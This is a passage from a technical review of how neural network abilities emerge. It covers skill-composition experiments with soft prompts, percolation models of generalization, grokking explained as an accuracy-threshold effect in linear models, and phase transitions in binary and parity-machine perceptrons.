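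The argument assumes that the loss follows a smooth scaling law, that errors on the questions track the excess loss to within a small factor, such as 1.1, and that pieces of text combine skills at random. The last assumption matters most. With 10,000 skills there are about 4·10¹⁴ groups of four, far more than a training corpus could cover, so most groups in fresh text are new to the model. If a model's loss on such text keeps falling, the model must already be handling new combinations. Arora and Goyal therefore show what the scaling law implies about groups of skills, but not how a network learns to combine them. Because the argument assumes a smooth loss, it predicts gradual improvement, and they consider "slow emergence" the more accurate term.

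### Do skills compose independently?

The product formula assumes that a model with all the parts can also use them together. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (November 2026) tests this with six operations on strings of digits, such as moving the last digit to the front or replacing each digit d with 9 − d. The researchers taught each operation to a language model as a soft prompt, a block of 20 learned input vectors, while keeping the model's own weights fixed. They trained each block separately, never next to another new one. Then they placed two blocks in front of an eight-digit string and checked whether the model applied both operations in the right order. They tested 27 ordered pairs across three training runs, with 300 strings per condition.

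| Model | Product of single-skill accuracies | Both skills in one call | One skill per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.8% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.5% | 1.1% | 88.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100.0% | 3.1% | 100.0% |

The last column uses only the strings for which skipping an operation always gives a wrong answer. One skill failed in one of the 7B model's three training runs. Without that run, the model's product is 98.7% and its two-call accuracy is 98.1%. On all four models, every pair scored significantly below the product in at least two of the three runs. The models could perform both operations in sequence when they wrote out the intermediate string, but almost never without writing it out.

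Part of this failure is specific to soft prompts. Leaving an empty gap of 20 positions between a block and its digits reduced the skill's visible effect to below 20% in 63 of 66 cases. The new skills combined well with operations that the models already knew and that had appeared alongside the skills in training, with a median accuracy of 100% in both orders. When the researchers retrained each skill next to a fixed partner on the two smaller Qwen models, median accuracy on the pairs reached 98.0% and 95.3%. When they swapped the partner for a separately trained block that performed the same operation, it fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. High accuracy on each part alone is therefore weak evidence that two parts will work together.

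When a model learns skills together, its accuracy on combinations of them is closer to the product of its accuracies on the individual skills. The 1.5B model had 99.0% accuracy on single operations from its earlier training and 97.5% on pairs of different ones, where 98.0% would be expected if the two operations succeeded independently. The 7B model still fell short of the product, with 100% accuracy on single operations but 88.9% on pairs.

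Models also fall short on more ordinary tasks, though usually by less. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) joined grade-school math problems in pairs, so that the answer to the first was a number in the second. Most models of the time scored below the product of their accuracies on the separate problems. The shortfall was 2 to 12 times as large for cheap models as for expensive ones from the same family, even when the two did about equally well on single problems. Hosseini and colleagues found little sign that leaked test questions caused the shortfall. The models overlooked details when the prompt contained a second problem, and they made mistakes on the second problem even after solving the first.

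*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-step chains of facts. The models knew at least 19 of the 20 facts at each step but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. Asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, a model would typically stop halfway and answer "Denmark". *Composition Collapse* (2026) used only facts that the models knew reliably. Three models with 7 or 8 billion weights still failed on 10.8% to 16.7% of short chains, but Qwen3-8B failed on none of 360. Qwen3-8B did badly on a harder combination in *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026), a chess task that required converting a compact notation into a drawn board, reasoning about the board and converting back. After training on the separate steps, it got almost no exact matches on the full sequence, compared with 91% after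 training on the full sequence.

We can keep the product formula by adding a factor g for the chance that the model combines parts it already has:

P = g · p₁ · p₂ · … · p_n

In the soft-prompt experiment, g was between 1% and 7%. A composite score can then jump because g jumps, even while every subskill stays at 100%, so tests of the subskills would give no warning. If g rises smoothly, P is still smooth. The formula does not determine which happens, because g depends on how the network learns to combine subskills.

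### When a path has to exist

In the second way of combining parts, the model knows some direct links between items and can infer a new relation between two items only if a path of known links joins them. This is like building roads between random pairs of towns. At first, most towns can reach only a few others. Later, one connected network includes a large share of the towns. Percolation theory is the study of when such networks appear.

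Suppose that there are M items and that each pair has a direct link with probability c/M, so that an item has about c links on average. Let S be the share of items in the largest cluster. An item is outside this cluster if it has no link to anything inside it. For each of the other M − 1 items, the chance that it is inside the cluster and has a link to the first item is cS/M, so

1 − S = (1 − cS/M)^(M−1)

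As M grows, the right-hand side approaches e^(−cS), which gives

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

S = 0 always solves this equation. For small S, the right-hand side is about cS − c²S²/2, so a positive solution exists only if c is greater than 1. Just above that point, S is about 2(c − 1). At c = 1.5 the largest cluster contains 58% of the items, and at c = 2 it contains 80%. Below c = 1, every cluster contains a vanishing share of the items. S is an order parameter with a second-order transition at c = 1.

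A finite graph has no true kink. At c = 1, the largest cluster contains a share of the items on the order of M^(−1/3), which is very roughly 10% for a thousand items and 1% for a million. The curve, plotted against c, therefore sharpens as the graph grows.

### Percolation in trained transformers

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) looked for such a threshold in transformers, the networks behind most language models. They trained the networks on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten separate classes. Each entity had links to a random 15% of the properties in its class. The networks learned to produce valid sentences, unscramble shuffled ones and build sentences around given words. Every training step used new sentences, so the networks could not improve by training repeatedly on the same ones.

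The networks learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps they suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and the loss dropped as well. Matching entities with descriptive properties took longer. The score for this stayed slightly above 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes, until about 10,000 steps. It then grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data and reached 30% to 35%. Lubana and colleagues calculate that memorizing the pairs seen by the time of the change could give a score of at most 20%, so they conclude that the networks had started to infer pairs they had not seen.

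Their percolation model treats every observed pair as a link. If the text has described a lawyer as stoic and a man as both stoic and tall, a path of three links leads from "lawyer" to "tall". Let E and K be the numbers of entities and properties, and r the chance that a possible pair has appeared. An entity then has links to about rK properties, and each of those to about rE other entities. Paths keep branching if r²EK is greater than 1, so the threshold is

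r = 1/√(EK)

At that point the text has included about √(EK) pairs, or roughly 4,000 for this language. Since training keeps adding new pairs, the number of steps before generalization begins should grow as √(EK).

Lubana and colleagues tested this by varying the number of descriptive properties while keeping the number of entities fixed. When they divided training time by √K, the points where performance began to grow lined up. This held both for the share of sentences with valid pairs and for the average probability the networks gave to valid properties. The second measure is continuous, so an all-or-nothing scoring rule cannot explain its bend.

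The fit is good evidence for the predicted exponent of 0.5, but the model does not predict the constant in front of √(EK). Unscrambling did not fit the prediction, because its onset grew as K^1.5. When the number of entities doubled, that exponent moved close to 2, while the exponent for valid pairs stayed at 0.5. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this but suspect an interaction with other things the network has to learn. Their test shows that the onset moves as percolation predicts, but it does not show that the bend gets sharper in larger systems.

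*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) presents a solved model that shows more directly how one missing link can block many inferences. The networks place each entity at a point and represent each relation as a displacement, so a two-step inference adds two displacements. The training facts are linear equations for these points and displacements. If the equations leave a rule for combining relations undetermined, more training on the same facts does not determine it. Rydel added a single fact that determined the rule. After 2,000 more passes through the data, networks with one, two and three layers answered 77.4%, 100% and 100% of the withheld questions, compared with 10.9%, 3.2% and 2.6% without the extra fact.

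Adding the one fact abruptly changes what the data determine. The one-layer network's error in the rule is then a sum of decaying exponentials, so it changes smoothly over time. Rydel also built these worlds so that one fact would be enough. In a large random graph, by contrast, a typical new link joins clusters too small to matter, so S grows continuously above the threshold.

### A graph of skills

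*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) uses skills as the items instead of entities and properties. In its model, a network learns concepts from text and builds levels of skills on them, with advanced skills depending on simpler ones. Two skills are linked if their concepts appear together often enough in the training text and the network has learned everything the skills depend on. The network can combine two skills if a path of these links connects them.

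At each level, the largest cluster obeys the equation derived above, so its share S becomes positive when the average number of links, c, passes 1. A task that needs m skills from this level succeeds at least when all m are in the cluster, so accuracy is at least S^m. This lower bound combines the two mechanisms, and the product softens the threshold. Just above c = 1, S^m grows as (c − 1)^m. For m = 5, the bound is only 7% at c = 1.5 and 32% at c = 2. Accuracy could therefore rise this gradually from zero even when S has a true transition.

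Nayak and Varshney nevertheless plot a steep step against model size. The step appears to be steep mainly because links become common over a narrow range of sizes, since each link needs a minimum number of joint appearances in the text. The average number of links therefore rises quickly from below 1 to well above 1. When a task mixes skills from many levels, the steps occur at different sizes, so their average rises smoothly. If the levels form separate groups, the average has plateaus between the rises, and they infer that a plateau may precede another rise.

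Their emergence curves come from numerical examples with 100 levels and 1,000 skills per level. Unlike Lubana and colleagues, they do not compare these curves with trained networks. The rule that a path of links is enough is also a strong assumption, because models often fail to combine even two things they have learned.

### Products and paths in the large-size limit

With a fixed number of subskills, a product of smooth success rates is smooth, however steep it looks. Adding subskills moves the toy model's curve to later times without making it steeper. A step appears if we let n go to infinity and measure time in units of ln n/λ, since P tends to 0 before time 1 and to 1 after it. But at any positive time on this scale, even before time 1, the share of subskills the network has learned tends to 1. The step appears because success requires the last few subskills too, and giving partial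 credit for each subskill removes it.

Partial credit does not remove a percolation threshold. The share of item pairs connected by a path already gives partial credit, because it counts each pair separately. In the limit of many items, this share is S², which is exactly zero up to c = 1 and positive above it, even though the number of known links grows smoothly throughout.

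## Can an accuracy threshold alone make a network seem to generalize suddenly during training?

A network can fit its training examples perfectly and still do no better than chance on new ones. If training continues, performance on new examples sometimes climbs to nearly perfect much later. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 for a small transformer learning modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and called it grokking. The late climb does not by itself show that the network switched at that moment from memorizing examples to learning a general rule.

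In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) solved a model in which the same late climb occurs without any understanding. The teacher has d random weights and labels an input of d numbers by multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. The student has the same form but starts from different random weights. It trains on N inputs, with entries drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, to minimize the mean squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

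Let D be the vector of differences between the student's weights and the teacher's. The student's error on an input x is D·x, and the two losses are

loss on new data: L = |D|²

training loss: L_train = DᵀΣD

where Σ is a matrix that describes how much the training inputs vary in each direction. Both losses start at about 1.

A finite set of random inputs varies more in some directions than in others. Σ has d perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and the mean squared size of the training inputs along each one is a number ν. If we treat training as continuous, with learning rate η, the error along such a direction shrinks as e^(−2ηνt) after t steps. Averaged over directions, the losses are

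L = average of e^(−4ηνt)

L_train = average of ν·e^(−4ηνt)

The student learns slowly along directions with a small ν because the training inputs barely vary there. The training loss weights errors in those directions by ν, so they hardly affect it, but they count in full toward the loss on new data. The loss on new data therefore falls more slowly than the training loss. It also obeys dL/dt = −4η·L_train, where L is the loss on new data, so the better the student fits its training data, the more slowly it improves on new data.

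In the large-size limit, the spread of ν depends only on the ratio λ = d/N. At λ = 0.9, ν ranges from 0.0026 to 3.8. Levi and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 dimensions, and the losses matched the predicted curves without any fitted parameters.

### From loss to accuracy

The student's outputs are continuous numbers, so the task has no natural notion of a correct answer. Levi and colleagues borrowed one from Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, who had imitated classification by counting a prediction as correct if its error was below a chosen tolerance. In the linear model, the squared error has to be below ε. On a new input, the error D·x is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is itself normal, with mean zero and variance L. The chance that it lies between −√ε and √ε is

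accuracy = Erf(√(ε/(2L)))

where Erf is the error function, a standard S-shaped function. Accuracy is about 8% when the loss is 100ε, 25% at 10ε, 68% at ε and 95% at ε/4. The same formula gives training accuracy from the training loss.

The table applies these formulas to λ = 0.9, a learning rate of 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.001.

| Step | Training loss | Training accuracy | Loss on new data | Test accuracy |
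|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3% | 1 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.036 | 13% | 0.25 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 66% | 0.051 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.000013 | 100% | 0.0025 | 47% |
| 20,000 | 0.0000016 | 100% | 0.00040 | 89% |
| 30,000 | 0.0000003 | 100% | 0.000085 | 99.9% |

The loss on new data falls by a factor of about 20 in the first 1,000 steps, but test accuracy rises by only 8 points. By step 10,000, the loss has fallen by another factor of about 20, and accuracy has risen by a further 36 points. The tolerance does not appear in the equation for D, so crossing it does not change how the student learns. Late in training, the loss decays almost exponentially. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this model is an artifact of how they define accuracy.

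They also tried students with many outputs, whose errors are small relative to the tolerance from the beginning. With enough outputs, both accuracies are close to 100% soon after training starts and grokking disappears, even though the loss on new data still lags behind the training loss.

That lag exists in the loss itself, which does not depend on the chosen tolerance. At step 10,000, the loss on new data is about 190 times the training loss. The scoring rule only turns two smooth loss curves, one trailing the other, into two separate rises in accuracy.

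### How long is the delay, and how steep is the climb?

Late in training, the slowest directions dominate both losses. Each loss then shrinks at a rate close to 4η(1−√λ)² per step, and the loss on new data approaches 1/(1−√λ)² times the training loss, or 380 times at λ = 0.9. The delay between the two accuracy curves is the time it takes to shrink by that factor:

Δt = ln(1/(1−√λ)) / (2η(1−√λ)²)

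At λ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01, the formula gives a delay of 2.97/0.0000527, or about 56,000 steps. It holds only as the tolerance approaches zero. With a tolerance of 0.001, the late-time expressions for the two losses give 95% training accuracy at about step 2,400 and 95% test accuracy at about step 23,000, so the delay is closer to 20,000 steps.

The climb in accuracy is not very sudden. For accuracy to go from 10% to 90%, the loss has to fall 171-fold, whatever the tolerance. In the example, this happens between about steps 800 and 20,000. The climb looks steep mainly because time is plotted on a logarithmic axis, which *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) describes as common in plots of grokking. A stricter tolerance makes the climb start later and last longer, up to a limit of about 49,000 steps, although the later start can make it look steeper on a logarithmic axis.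 A threshold alone can therefore make accuracy climb late, but in this model the climb takes about as long as the delay.

*Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (Miller, Gleeson and colleagues, 2024) measured the steepness by fitting an error function of time to the training and test accuracy curves, which gives each curve a midpoint and a slope. In the linear model, the slope of the test curve decreased as the delay grew relative to the training time. This follows from the formulas above, since raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens the delay from 56,000 steps to 10.5 million but also makes the late fall in the loss about 105 times slower.

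They found the same trend in a two-layer network that learned whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. To lengthen the delay, they added irrelevant random bits to the input. They tentatively attribute this network's behavior to a slow pressure toward simpler solutions. The linear model lacks that pressure, so the shared trend is weak evidence for a shared cause. Researchers also disagree about whether grokking has to be sharp. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, count gradual climbs as grokking too.

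### A genuine transition in the same model

The linear model also has a loss transition, but the control parameter is the ratio λ instead of training time. With at least as many examples as dimensions, the examples determine every weight, and the loss on new data eventually reaches zero. With fewer examples, the training inputs do not vary at all in d − N directions. The student gets no information about these directions, so its initial error there never shrinks. They make up a share 1 − 1/λ of all directions, which gives

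final loss on new data = 0 if λ ≤ 1, and 1 − 1/λ if λ > 1

The final loss has a kink at λ = 1 and grows continuously from zero above it, as in a second-order transition. Its formula contains no tolerance. But the kink appears only in the limit of infinite training time, and after any finite number of steps the loss on new data is a smooth function of λ, even in the large-size limit.

As λ approaches 1 from below, the smallest ν approaches zero and training slows down without limit, which physicists call critical slowing down. The formula gives a delay of about 700 steps at λ = 0.5, 56,000 at 0.9 and 10.5 million at 0.99, and the delay diverges at 1. At λ = 1 exactly, the loss on new data falls as 0.28/√(ηt) instead of exponentially. With a tolerance of 0.001, training accuracy would reach 95% after about 2,700 steps and test accuracy after about 127 million.

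The scoring rule would also make this transition look like a jump on a plot of final accuracy, although the final loss only has a kink. When λ rises from 1 to 1.01, the final loss rises only from 0 to 0.01, but at the same tolerance the final accuracy drops from 100% to 25%.

### When accuracy is not a function of the loss

Levi and colleagues call the explicit link between accuracy and loss a "useful peculiarity" of their model. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, solve a model without this link. One input feature always has the sign of the label, and the others are noise. For a new input with label y = ±1, the output is θy plus noise of standard deviation w, where θ measures how much the model uses the informative feature and w is the size of its weights on the noise features.

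An answer counts as correct if its sign is correct, so accuracy depends only on θ/w, while the mean squared error is (1−θ)² + w². With θ = 1 and w = 0.5, accuracy is 97.7% and the error is 0.25. With θ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, accuracy is still 97.7%, but the error is 0.81. Gning and Dohmatob also find that when there are nearly as many noise features as examples, the model can learn most of θ long before it reaches a given test accuracy. In that case, even a small remaining gap in θ comes with large weights on the noise.

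Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, who also developed the linear model, later dropped the tolerance in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024). They study a linear classifier on two clouds of points, which are well separated in one direction and noisy in all the others. A prediction is correct if the point falls on the right side of the boundary. The critical ratio of dimensions to examples is 1/2. Above it, the noise alone is almost always enough to separate the training examples, so the classifier keeps relying on noise and never becomes perfect on new points. Below it, the noise is not enough, and the classifier eventually gets every new point right.

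When the ratio is just below 1/2, the noise alone is almost enough to separate the training set, and training can linger near the solution that relies on it. If the noise is strong, this delay has no upper limit. The transition also sharpens as the number of dimensions grows, as a genuine transition should. At a ratio of 0.45, the paper's formula gives a 7% chance that noise alone separates the training set in 100 dimensions, but only about a one-in-a-million chance in 1,000 dimensions.

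Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking generally happens near critical points like this one. They suggest that the critical quantity in modular arithmetic is the share of all possible problems that the network trains on. Unlike in modular arithmetic, test accuracy in their model usually rises from the start. They made it stay at chance before rising by moving the ratio closer to 1/2 and using Adam, a training method that adapts its step sizes.

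Generalization can also be delayed without a critical ratio. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, find a delay in ordinary classification accuracy on cleanly separated data. If most of the training points nearest the boundary belong to one class, they push the boundary off center, and it takes a long time to recover. Delays can also appear in the loss itself, without any accuracy measure. For linear regression with a penalty on large weights, Xu and colleagues prove that the loss on new data can stay high long after the training loss has become tiny. Weakening the penalty can make this delay arbitrarily long.

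### Does the threshold explain grokking in modular arithmetic?

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) repeated the teacher-student task from *Omnigrok* and plotted the accuracy of a single training run at several tolerances. Some tolerances produced apparent grokking and others did not, while the training and test losses fell together throughout. They called the grokking on this task a mirage.

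In modular arithmetic, the delay also appeared in the loss. Training accuracy reached 100% after about 2,000 passes through the data, when the training loss was about 0.06. The test loss fell below 0.06 only after 3,000 to 4,000 passes, just as test accuracy rose. The timing alone would fit the linear model, where accuracy also rises when the loss crosses a certain level.

The shape of the test loss is more informative. In the linear model without a weight penalty, the loss on new data is a sum of decaying exponentials, so it never rises, and the percentage by which it falls per step never grows. A test loss that rises first, or stays flat and then drops, must have another cause. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports such a curve for a small network, whose test loss peaks right before its test accuracy starts to rise.

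Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, found that test loss can stay flat and then drop in a system that is not a neural network. They fitted a kernel machine, which predicts by comparing new inputs with the training examples. They then reweighted the input features by how strongly each affected the machine's output, and repeated both steps. Training loss was zero in every round. On arithmetic modulo 61, test loss barely changed for eight rounds and then dropped sharply, while accuracy rose to 100%.

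The error on the correct answer's output followed the same pattern, so averaging over the 61 possible answers did not hide steady progress. Two measures of the feature weights' structure did improve gradually from the start. One of them compares the weights with those of the fully trained model, so nobody could have used it to forecast the drop.

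## In which exactly solved models does the error itself jump?

A perceptron is a single-layer neural network that multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the sum. If the weights can take any value, its error on new examples falls smoothly as the training set grows. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990), in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, showed that if the weights can only be +1 or −1, the error can drop abruptly to zero.

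The full calculation is difficult, but *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) also studies a limit in which it takes a few lines. The derivation below follows *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited* (Biehl, 2021).

### Overlap, error and entropy

A teacher perceptron with N random weights of +1 or −1 labels random inputs, and a student with weights of the same kind learns from the labels. The order parameter is the overlap

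R = (w₁w₁\* + w₂w₂\* + … + w_N w_N\*) / N

where w stands for the student's weights and w\* for the teacher's. The share of weights that the student has right is (1 + R)/2, so R is 0 for a guessing student and 1 for a perfect one.

Each perceptron splits the space of inputs with a flat boundary at right angles to its weight vector. The student and the teacher disagree on inputs that lie between their two boundaries, and the chance of this depends only on the angle between the weight vectors. The error on new examples is therefore

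ε(R) = arccos(R)/π

A student with 90% of its weights right has R = 0.8 and still gets 20% of new examples wrong. With 99% right, it gets 6.4% wrong.

Training here is a random search that changes a few weights at a time and favors changes that reduce the number of mistakes. If it runs for long enough, it reaches a set of weights that makes E mistakes on the training examples with a probability proportional to e^(−E/T). The temperature T sets how random the search is. At a high temperature each example has little influence, so the number of examples P has to grow along with T. The control parameter is the rescaled number of examples

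α = P/(NT)

With so many examples, the student makes mistakes on the training set at the same rate as on new inputs. Each set of weights with overlap R then has a probability proportional to e^(−Nαε(R)).

Many sets of weights share the same overlap, because there are many ways to choose which weights are wrong. Let x = (1−R)/2 be the share of wrong weights. For large N, the number of sets with this share grows as e^(Ns(R)), where

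s(R) = −x·ln x − (1−x)·ln(1−x)

is the entropy of mixing. It is largest at R = 0, where it equals ln 2, and it is zero at R = 1, because only one set of weights matches the teacher exactly. Multiplying the number of sets by the probability of each gives a total probability proportional to e^(−Nf(R)), with

f(R) = α·arccos(R)/π − s(R)

In a large network, almost all of the probability sits at the overlap with the lowest f, which physicists call a free energy. Adding examples moves this minimum toward overlaps with low error, while the entropy moves it toward overlaps that many students share.

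### Two competing minima

For every α, both terms of f are zero at R = 1, and this point is a local minimum. When the share x of wrong weights is small, the error is about 2√x/π and the entropy is about x·ln(1/x). For small enough x, the error term outweighs the entropy, so f rises as the student moves away from the teacher.

Setting the slope of f to zero gives any other minimum:

α = π·√(1−R²)·artanh(R)

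where artanh(R) is half the logarithm of (1+R)/(1−R). As R goes from 0 to 1, the right-hand side climbs from 0 to 2.08, which it reaches at R = 0.83, and then falls back to 0. For any α below 2.08, the equation therefore has two solutions. The one with the smaller R is a minimum, where the student has partly learned the rule. The other is the top of the barrier between this minimum and R = 1.

The table follows the partly learned state as α grows. The last column gives the error for a perceptron with continuous weights.

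| α | R, partly learned | Error, partly learned | f, partly learned | Error, continuous weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.449 | −0.456 | 0.450 |
| 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.395 | −0.245 | 0.402 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.333 | −0.062 | 0.358 |
| 1.696 | 0.58 | 0.303 | 0 | 0.342 |
| 1.8 | 0.63 | 0.285 | 0.031 | 0.334 |
| 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.238 | 0.083 | 0.320 |
| 2.082 | 0.83 | 0.186 | 0.101 | 0.314 |
| 2.2 | none | none | none | 0.306 |

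The partly learned state has the lower f until α reaches about 1.696 (Biehl gives 1.69), where f is zero in both states. Beyond that point the perfect state has the lower f, so the most probable overlap jumps from 0.58 to 1 and the error drops from 0.30 to 0 in a first-order transition.

In a finite network, the change is spread over a small range of α. Close to the transition, the odds of the perfect state grow roughly as e^(0.303N(α−1.696)), where 0.303 is the difference in error between the two states. The probability of the perfect state therefore rises from 10% to 90% as α increases by about 14.5/N, which is 0.15 for a hundred weights and 0.0015 for ten thousand.

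### The same perceptron with continuous weights

Now let the weights be any real numbers, with only the length of the whole weight vector fixed. The formula for the error stays the same, but the entropy becomes

s(R) = ½·ln(1−R²)

up to a constant. It goes to minus infinity as R approaches 1, since a student with continuous weights can always be a little closer to the teacher. Perfect agreement is therefore never the best state at a finite α. Minimizing f gives

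R = α/√(α² + π²)

This is the only minimum. As α increases, R rises and the error falls, both smoothly, with the error approaching 1/α for large α. Up to α = 1, the two kinds of perceptron have almost the same error, and an observer would see no sign in that range that one of them is about to jump.

The equations for zero slope show where the difference comes from. With continuous weights, the equation is α = πR/√(1−R²), and its right-hand side always increases with R. In both cases, the right-hand side is the student's loss of entropy from a small increase in R, divided by the resulting reduction in error. If this ratio keeps rising, each further step toward the teacher needs more data than the last, and learning is gradual. If the ratio falls over some range, data that are enough for the first step in that range are more than enough for the next, so R jumps across it.

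Seung and colleagues similarly found that, in a wider class of networks, the error eventually falls as a power of the number of examples if both the weights and the output function are smooth. Other networks can jump to perfect performance if they can represent the teacher's rule exactly.

### Metastability and hysteresis

Between α = 1.696 and 2.082, the partly learned state is no longer the best one but is still a local minimum, so a search that changes a few weights at a time has to cross a barrier to leave it. At α = 1.8, the top of the barrier is at R = 0.95, where f is 0.034 higher than in the partly learned state. With a hundred weights, the student is about 30 times less likely to be at the top of the barrier than in the partly learned state, so it will cross fairly soon. With a thousand weights, the factor is about 10¹⁵, so the partly learned state is metastable and, for practical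 purposes, training stays in it.

The barrier shrinks as α grows and disappears at α = 2.082, which physicists call a spinodal point. A large network trained on a gradually growing data set would therefore jump only there. Its error would drop from 0.19 to 0, instead of from 0.30 to 0 at the transition. So the position and size of an observed jump depend partly on how long training runs.

The jump also depends on where training starts. If the student begins with the teacher's weights and α then decreases, it can stay at R = 1 even when α is far below 1.696, because that point remains a local minimum. Biehl notes that simulations of training have shown this dependence on history, called hysteresis. At α = 1.8, two students trained on the same examples at the same temperature can have errors of zero and 28%, so separate runs can fall into two groups.

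### When training misses what the data determine

At the opposite extreme, T is zero and the student must fit every training example. The physicist Géza Györgyi showed in 1990 that the binary perceptron still jumps to perfect generalization, at 1.245 examples per weight. This ratio uses the actual number of examples, so it is not comparable with the rescaled 1.696.

The calculation at zero temperature uses the replica method, a technique for averaging over random training sets that is not rigorous in general. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) later proved the replica results for the teacher-student perceptron. Seung and colleagues found that the high-temperature limit approximates the full theory very well when the student can represent the rule exactly, but generally fails when it cannot.

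The figure of 1.245 examples per weight is close to the lower limit of one. The teacher's N weights contain N bits of information and each label supplies at most one bit, so no method could identify the teacher from fewer than N examples.

According to Scardecchia (2025), in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, exponentially many sets of weights fit the examples below the threshold of 1.245, but above it the teacher's weights are typically the only ones that do. A student that fits all its examples has zero training error on both sides of the threshold, so the jump appears only in the error on new examples.

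According to *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023), the poorly generalizing state remains metastable up to 1.492 examples per weight. Between 1.245 and 1.492, the data determine the teacher's weights, but an algorithm that starts from random weights can get stuck before finding them. Physicists call this a hard phase. *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (2022) describes the binary perceptron as possibly one of the earliest known examples of such a gap between what the data determine and what an algorithm can learn. It also finds a first-order transition for problems with more than two classes.

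Scardecchia lists four algorithms that solve the teacher-student problem, at least outside a window from about 1.0 to 1.5 examples per weight. Most solutions are isolated, with no other solution nearby, and an algorithm that improves its weights gradually gets little guidance toward them. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) gives the result in its title for the related problem of fitting random labels. An algorithm is stable if a small change in the data changes its output only slightly, and Scardecchia counts stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, as stable. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) compares a hard phase to a one-way function in cryptography, because computing the labels from the weights is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to recover the weights from the labels.

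Below the threshold, successful algorithms find rare solutions that lie in dense clusters and generalize better than typical ones. The theory of the typical solution therefore shows what the data determine but can be wrong about what a particular algorithm finds.

### Jumps with continuous weights

Binary weights are not necessary for a jump. A parity machine consists of K perceptrons, its hidden units, and outputs the product of their signs. Suppose that each hidden unit reads its own part of the input, and that each has overlap R with the matching unit of a teacher of the same design. The average agreement between the two outputs is then a product of K equal factors, so the error is

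ε = ½ − ½·((2/π)·arcsin R)^K

At R = 0.2, the error is 0.436 for one hidden unit, 0.492 for two and 0.499 for three. With three units, a student that has learned a little about every unit still does barely better than guessing.

We can repeat the high-temperature calculation for this machine with continuous weights. For small R, the free energy is approximately

f ≈ α/2 + R²/2 − (α/2)·(2R/π)^K

The R² term is the entropy cost of learning, and the last term is the gain from a lower error. The power K decides how learning begins:

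- With one hidden unit, the gain is proportional to R. It exceeds the cost for small R at any α, so the student starts to learn immediately.
- With two, both terms are proportional to R². Nothing happens until α reaches π²/4, or about 2.47, and R then grows continuously from zero. This is a second-order transition.
- With three, the gain is proportional to R³, which is smaller than the cost when R is small, however large α is. R = 0 therefore always remains a local minimum. The full formula has a second minimum far away, which becomes the lower one at α ≈ 4.55. R then jumps from 0 to 0.93 and the error drops from 0.5 to 0.28.

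Schottky and Krey (1997), in *Phase transitions in the generalization behaviour of multilayer perceptrons*, found the same pattern at zero temperature for many ways of combining hidden units. How learning starts depends on the smallest number of hidden units whose outputs together carry any information about the final answer. If the number is one, as in a majority vote, learning starts with the first examples. If it is two, the onset can be continuous or abrupt, and if it is three or more, the onset is always abrupt. In a parity machine the number is K, all of the hidden units, because any sign left out can reverse the answer.

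For the parity machine with two hidden units, their formula gives an onset of π²/8, or about 1.23 examples per weight. Kinzel (1997) points out in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* that a parity machine with more than one hidden unit can, below its threshold, perfectly fit a number of examples proportional to N and still be at chance on new ones. Most of these transitions still occur when some labels are wrong. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the student allows for this, the onset for two units rises to about 1.93 examples per weight.

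In the teacher-student model in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, the transition is also second-order when the units interact in pairs and first-order when they interact in groups of three or more. In the second-order case, the state in which the student has learned nothing becomes unstable once there is enough data, so a student can learn from any starting point. In the first-order case, that state can remain locally stable, and a student that starts from random weights can get stuck there.

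Giving a parity machine binary weights adds a further jump. According to *The committee machine* (2018), the data determine such a machine with two hidden units at a sample complexity of 2.00. A standard message-passing algorithm, which repeatedly updates its estimate of each weight, reaches the perfect solution only at 3.03.

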